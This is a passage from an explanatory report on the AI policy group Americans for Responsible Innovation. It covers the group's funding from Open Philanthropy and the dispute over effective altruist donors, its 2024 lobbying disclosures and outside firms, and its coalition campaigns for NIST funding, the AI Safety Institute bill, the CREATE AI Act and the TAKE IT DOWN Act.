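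The same year, Open Philanthropy, a large institutional donor, recommended $3 million over two years for ARI's general support. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also announced a separate grant of $3 million over two years for CRI. At the end of 2024, unpaid pledges to CRI came to exactly half that amount, which would be consistent with a grant paid in two equal installments.

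The grant to ARI came through the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, itself a 501(c)(4). ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists Tuna as the fund's president and Moskovitz as a director. According to Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, which draws on the fund's tax filings, the fund gave ARI $2,948,728 in 2024, its second-largest grant of the year. The figure is a little below $3 million, probably because accountants discount money due later. If ARI recorded the grant at the same value, the grant made up about 56 percent of the gifts ARI reported for 2024.

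Impala, a nonprofit database, wrongly credits the fund with giving ARI $16.8 million. That is the fund's total for all 29 of its grants that year, as Kindora's list of them confirms, and it is more than three times ARI's entire income.

The current supporters listed on ARI's website include three organizations: Coefficient Giving; Omidyar Network, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife established; and Inclusive Abundance Action, an advocacy group. The individuals listed are Brad and Julie Carson, Gastfriend and Caroline Mehl, and Steve Newman. The page does not give amounts.

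The prediction that individuals would fund ARI therefore proved wrong in less than a year, at least in its plain sense. A reader in March 2024 would hardly have expected one grantmaker to provide more than half of the year's gifts, though one could argue that Moskovitz and Tuna are individuals too and that the important contrast was with industry. ARI's current rule against corporate and foreign money describes its funding more accurately than the original promise did.

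### The dispute over effective altruist donors

Critics attacked Open Philanthropy's role in AI policy before it funded ARI. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the report for Fortune, described it as having ties to leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

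ARI's grant makes this concern more relevant. A Senate office could have a fellow whose salary came from Open Philanthropy and then hear from a lobbyist whose employer depended on the same donor. The two might give similar advice, and the senator could mistake it for independent agreement. Open Philanthropy and ARI now publish the connection, which reduces the problem but does not remove it, because few people check the funding of everyone who advises them.

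David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, went much further, claiming that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had paid for a worldwide campaign warning of godlike AI (Fortune, 2025). As evidence, he cited polls in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. The gap is real, but it is a poor measure of what the donations achieved, because the two countries also have different media, governments and job markets, any of which could have contributed to it.

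The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports a complaint more relevant to ARI's claim to be bipartisan. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, argues that the effective altruist movement tends to "hire enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while its staff, donors and policies stay mostly Democratic. ARI partly fitted this description in 2024, with a Republican-side lobbyist, a Republican-appointed adviser and a Democrat as its top executive. But Thallam had the same title as Calidas, which would be unusual for a token hire.

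ARI says on its website that it is "run fully independently of our donors", but the site does not answer such critics in detail. Some evidence supports the claim. The founders started ARI with their own money and announced its mission and five proposals while still describing it as self-funded. Open Philanthropy's grant was for general support, so ARI could decide how to spend it. ARI's agenda has also grown to include more everyday harms, such as deceptive election content, although Open Philanthropy had classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. If the donor had been steering ARI toward catastrophic risks, the agenda would probably have narrowed.

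None of this rules out indirect influence. A donor that can fund groups it already agrees with does not need to give them orders. Axios described Gastfriend as an effective altruist at ARI's launch, so he and the grantmaker may have agreed on a good deal from the start. The grant then allowed ARI to grow far beyond what its founders had been spending. With $30,427 in unrestricted reserves, ARI would have struggled if it lost its largest donor, and that risk could have influenced its decisions even if nobody mentioned it. The strongest evidence of independence would be a public disagreement with Coefficient Giving on an issue the donor cared about, followed by a renewed grant.

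### Anthropic and Public First Action

Carson's later work made it harder for him to keep his distance from industry. In 2025 he and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, created Public First, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. They wanted to counter Leading the Future, an industry-backed network that opposes many AI regulations. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the advocacy group in Carson and Stewart's network. A spokesman said the money was for educating the public about AI policy, not for political purposes. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google and other technology companies have also given.

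ARI's rule would have barred it from taking Anthropic's money. The gift went to Public First Action, a separate organization, so ARI kept its promise. But Carson was president of ARI when he co-founded the other group, and at ARI's launch he had argued that technology companies were too conflicted to speak for the public. The best defense of the gift is that Anthropic was supporting limits on its own products. The company could still benefit from such limits, since a rule can cost a large developer less than it costs a smaller rival. ARI warns of this danger, which it calls regulatory capture, in its ten principles.

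## Lobbying and legislation in 2024

ARI refuses corporate money, but in 2024 it often lobbied Congress alongside large technology companies. It mainly sought more money for NIST, a law to make the AI Safety Institute permanent, shared computing power for researchers, and the removal of nonconsensual intimate images from online platforms. Congress has passed a law on only the last of these, in 2025.

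### What ARI disclosed

ARI's registration as a lobbying organization took effect on March 11, 2024, five days after its launch. Federal law requires an organization to register once it employs someone to lobby regularly, and then to report every quarter.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses for July through September. It listed Calidas and Thallam as its lobbyists and said they had contacted only the House and Senate. It reported lobbying on two subjects: "responsible governance" of AI and other emerging technologies, and AI in the bills to fund the Commerce Department for fiscal 2025. At that rate, a full year of lobbying would total $920,000. ARI's tax return shows $1.36 million for advocacy and lobbying in 2024, but that figure includes work not covered by the disclosure law.

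The report gives no bill numbers, although ARI led a public letter that July in support of a particular Senate bill. According to the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a report must give the number of any bill the lobbyists worked on and describe the issue well enough for the public to understand it. The guidance does not have the force of law, but on this point it quotes the statute. A reader could not tell from ARI's wording which bills the group supported. ARI has since been more specific. Legis1, which sells lobbying data, lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act among the bills ARI later reported lobbying on.

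The law allows other omissions. Lobbyists do not have to name the members or aides they met or say which side they took. An organization lists only people who are paid, make more than one lobbying contact, and spend at least 20 percent of their time for it on lobbying over three months. Carson took no pay from ARI in 2024, so he could have met senators without appearing in its reports. Conversations with most career civil servants do not count as lobbying contacts, nor do comments that a group files when an agency asks for the public's views. The third-quarter report therefore does not rule out contact between ARI and NIST's staff. Groups also do not have to report the cost of advertisements that urge people to call Congress, but ARI spent only $6,197 on all advertising that year.

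### The outside firms

According to Siviq, ARI also paid two lobbying firms in 2024, with $240,000 going to Navigators Global and $227,500 to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. The total of $467,500 was 18 percent of ARI's spending that year. ARI paid the law firm DLA Piper another $118,000 for advocacy and policy advice, which it did not classify as lobbying.

Kountoupes offered ARI contacts in both parties. The firm's filings for ARI, as ProPublica presents them, list six people. David Peluso had been chief of staff to two House Republicans, Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Gus Bilirakis. Patrick Hayes had been chief of staff to Senator Joe Manchin, for whom Calidas had also worked. MJ Kenny had worked for the Senate Democratic whip, Leslie Zelenko had worked for two Wisconsin Democrats, and Lisa Kountoupes had been a White House liaison to the House. Adam Hechavarria had been legislative director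 to Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who co-led the bill on the AI Safety Institute. The filings do not show whether Hechavarria contacted Young's office for ARI.

Adding these fees to the totals in ARI's own reports would count the same money twice. An organization with its own lobbyists must include what it pays outside firms in its reported spending, and the firms report those payments as income. ARI's $230,000 for the third quarter should therefore already include its payments to Navigators and Kountoupes. If the firms' fees were spread evenly over the year, they made up about half of that amount. Legis1 estimated in early 2026 that ARI had spent $2.81 million since April 2024. That estimate also counts some money twice if it includes the firms' reports as well as ARI's.

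Legis1 also lists only $140,000 for Navigators over the whole engagement, while ARI's tax return shows $240,000 for 2024 alone. Lobbying disclosure law and tax law define lobbying differently, which may explain some of the gap. The tax return is the better source for what ARI paid.

### ARI among the AI lobbyists

Many organizations were lobbying on AI before ARI arrived. Cheng and Tanglis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, counted 3,410 lobbyists on AI-related issues in 2023, more than twice as many as the year before. Their employer, the consumer group Public Citizen, favors stronger regulation. Corporations and business-aligned trade groups had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists. The Chamber of Commerce hired 81, Intuit 64 and Microsoft 60.

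The count overstates the number of people involved, which was 2,136, because a lobbyist who worked for two clients appears twice. The researchers searched filings for AI-related terms, so a bank's lobbyist who mentioned AI once among many banking issues counts as much as one who worked only on AI.

The 566 clients in the study had an average of six lobbyists each. ARI was well staffed for a single client, with two employees and six people at Kountoupes, not counting anyone from Navigators. But companies and trade groups had hired about 2,900 of the lobbyists in the study, and they outnumbered the groups that wanted new rules even if they did not agree on everything. The number of AI lobbyists has stayed about the same, with 3,570 in 2025 according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*.

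### April: money for NIST

ARI's first joint campaign concerned NIST's budget. On March 9, three days after ARI's launch, President Biden signed a fiscal 2024 spending law that provided $10 million for the AI Safety Institute but cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent.

On April 23, ARI and four other organizations sent a letter asking congressional appropriators to give NIST the full amount it had requested for AI work in fiscal 2025. The other four were BSA, a software trade association; the Center for AI Safety; the Federation of American Scientists; and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy. More than 90 organizations, companies and universities signed the letter, according to Gastfriend's *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (2024). In the letter, which the Federation of American Scientists (2024)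 published, the signers praised NIST's long record as an impartial developer of standards and warned that the cut to its budget created "major operational challenges" for its work on AI.

On July 25, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill with more money for NIST and for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. ARI had campaigned for the increases, and Gastfriend (2024) welcomed them the same day in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Inclusion of AI Funding*.

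Despite the committee vote ARI had won, the bill never became law. ARI made its case for NIST funding again in January 2025 in a policy memo, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). In March, Congress extended the previous year's funding through the end of fiscal 2025, keeping the cut to NIST. In a May letter seeking $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work, Public Knowledge (2025) noted that existing law let the agency spend up to $10 million a year on the institute. The White House had requested five times that amount in March 2024.

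### July to October: a legal basis for the AI Safety Institute

The Future of AI Innovation Act was ARI's largest effort of the year. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it in April with Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn. The bill would have written the AI Safety Institute into law and directed it to develop voluntary standards with industry. It also provided for research prizes and AI testbeds at the national laboratories, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*.

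On July 29, ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, sent a letter of support to the leaders of the responsible Senate and House committees. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) lists more than 45 signers. They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also the Center for AI Policy, which wanted permits for advanced AI, and the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

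Such different organizations could agree on the bill because it required little of anyone: the institute's standards and tests would be voluntary. The letter's argument also appealed to business. It quoted the institute's reasoning that "safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation". A company that sells AI to hospitals or banks benefits if a respected government body has worked out how to test it. Safety groups could later use the same tests to support binding rules, while some companies may have hoped that good voluntary standards would make such rules seem unnecessary.

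The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* publicized the letter the day it was sent. The committee approved the bill on July 31, by which time its seven sponsors included Democrats, Republicans and the independent Kyrsten Sinema, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. The House Science Committee later approved a companion measure, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu.

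With both bills out of committee, ITI and ARI (2024) wrote on October 21 to the leaders who decide what reaches the floor: Speaker Mike Johnson, Hakeem Jeffries, Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell. The letter asked them to agree on a final law before the end of the year. More than 60 organizations signed. Google and Anthropic, which had not signed in July, joined, as did Intel, Lockheed Martin and TechNet. The Future of Life Institute did not sign again. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, Carson called authorization "an easy, bipartisan step forward" and the most important AI policy Congress could pass that year.

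The October letter asked for an institute that would carry out "pre-deployment testing and evaluation", which was closer to what safety groups wanted than a general promise of standards. This was a small concession by the leading developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in August to let the institute test their models before release.

Congress adjourned without passing either bill. Republicans won the White House and both chambers on November 5, which probably gave them less reason to settle the matter with a Democratic Senate and president. Cantwell and Young reintroduced their bill on February 26, 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), to authorize the institute under its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still operates without a law authorizing it.

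### September: shared computing for researchers

ARI had a smaller part in the campaign for the CREATE AI Act. The bill would have permanently established the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, through which researchers and students could use shared computers, data and software. The National Science Foundation had begun a pilot version in January 2024. Training or closely studying a large model takes more computing power than most universities can afford, and supporters saw the resource as a way to let people outside the largest companies examine AI systems and build their own.

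TechNet led this campaign. In November 2023 it organized a letter from trade and research groups asking members of Congress to cosponsor the bill (TechNet, 2023). In September 2024 it organized a second letter, to the House leaders, and ARI was among the signers (TechNet, 2024). The signers argued that the resource would lower the cost of entering the field, spread innovation beyond Silicon Valley and help the United States compete with China. TechNet also included the act among seven AI bills it wanted Congress to pass that year. Axios observed that even bipartisan AI bills were proving difficult to advance (*TechNet endorses seven AI bills*, 2024).

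By November, committees in both chambers had approved the act, according to a joint letter published by SIIA (2024), another software trade association. The act went no further before Congress adjourned. Its supporters tried again in the next Congress. In June 2026, IEEE-USA (2026), which represents American engineers, urged the House Science Committee to approve the new version at a meeting that week.

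### December: the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The fourth bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, was the only one that would place duties on companies. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, Calidas's former employer, introduced it in June 2024. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that do not.

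Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to the removal rule. They argued that platforms with two days to decide would often delete lawful pictures to be safe, and that people could send false requests to silence critics. Supporters replied that the images the rule targeted spread within hours, so a slower process would do little to help victims.

ARI backed the bill in 2024. Of the group's four causes that year, the bill best fitted its stated concern with current harms. The Senate passed it without objection that December, and congressional leaders included it in a year-end spending deal that collapsed. The Senate passed it again in February 2025. The House followed in April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up their removal systems, so the law is now fully in force.

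### How much did ARI influence?

ARI's clearest achievement was bringing together groups that seldom worked together. Within five months of its launch, it was leading a coalition with ITI, one of the industry's main trade associations. ITI could easily have recruited Microsoft and Meta on its own, but would probably have had more trouble with organizations that wanted much stricter rules. Cantwell's committee evidently found the coalition useful, since it publicized the July letter two days before the vote.

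There is much less evidence that ARI changed what Congress did. Cantwell sponsored the bill and chaired the committee, and she had scheduled the vote before the letter appeared. Others had also been pressing for the same measures for some time. In late 2023, senators asked appropriators for $10 million for the institute in a letter published by the Office of Senator Todd Young. They got that sum in the law Biden signed three days after ARI's launch, too soon for ARI to deserve the credit. SIIA (2024) told Congress that it and the rest of the industry had been "robust advocates" for authorizing such a body. ARI joined the campaign for the CREATE AI Act ten months after it began.

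It is just as hard to credit ARI with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, even though it passed. Only two House members voted against the bill and First Lady Melania Trump backed it, so it did not depend on one small group's support. Calidas's history with Klobuchar could have helped ARI follow the bill's progress and offer help at the right time, but Klobuchar coauthored the bill and did not need persuading. Young also coauthored the institute bill and did not need persuading, however useful Hechavarria's connection to his office was.

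ARI's influence would be easier to see if a sponsor had added language it proposed, or if an undecided member had credited the group with changing their mind. Either may have happened in private, and lobbying reports would not show it. The October letter is the closest thing to a public test, because it asked four named leaders to take a particular action by a particular date. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and dozens of others backed it, but neither chamber held a floor vote on the institute bills.
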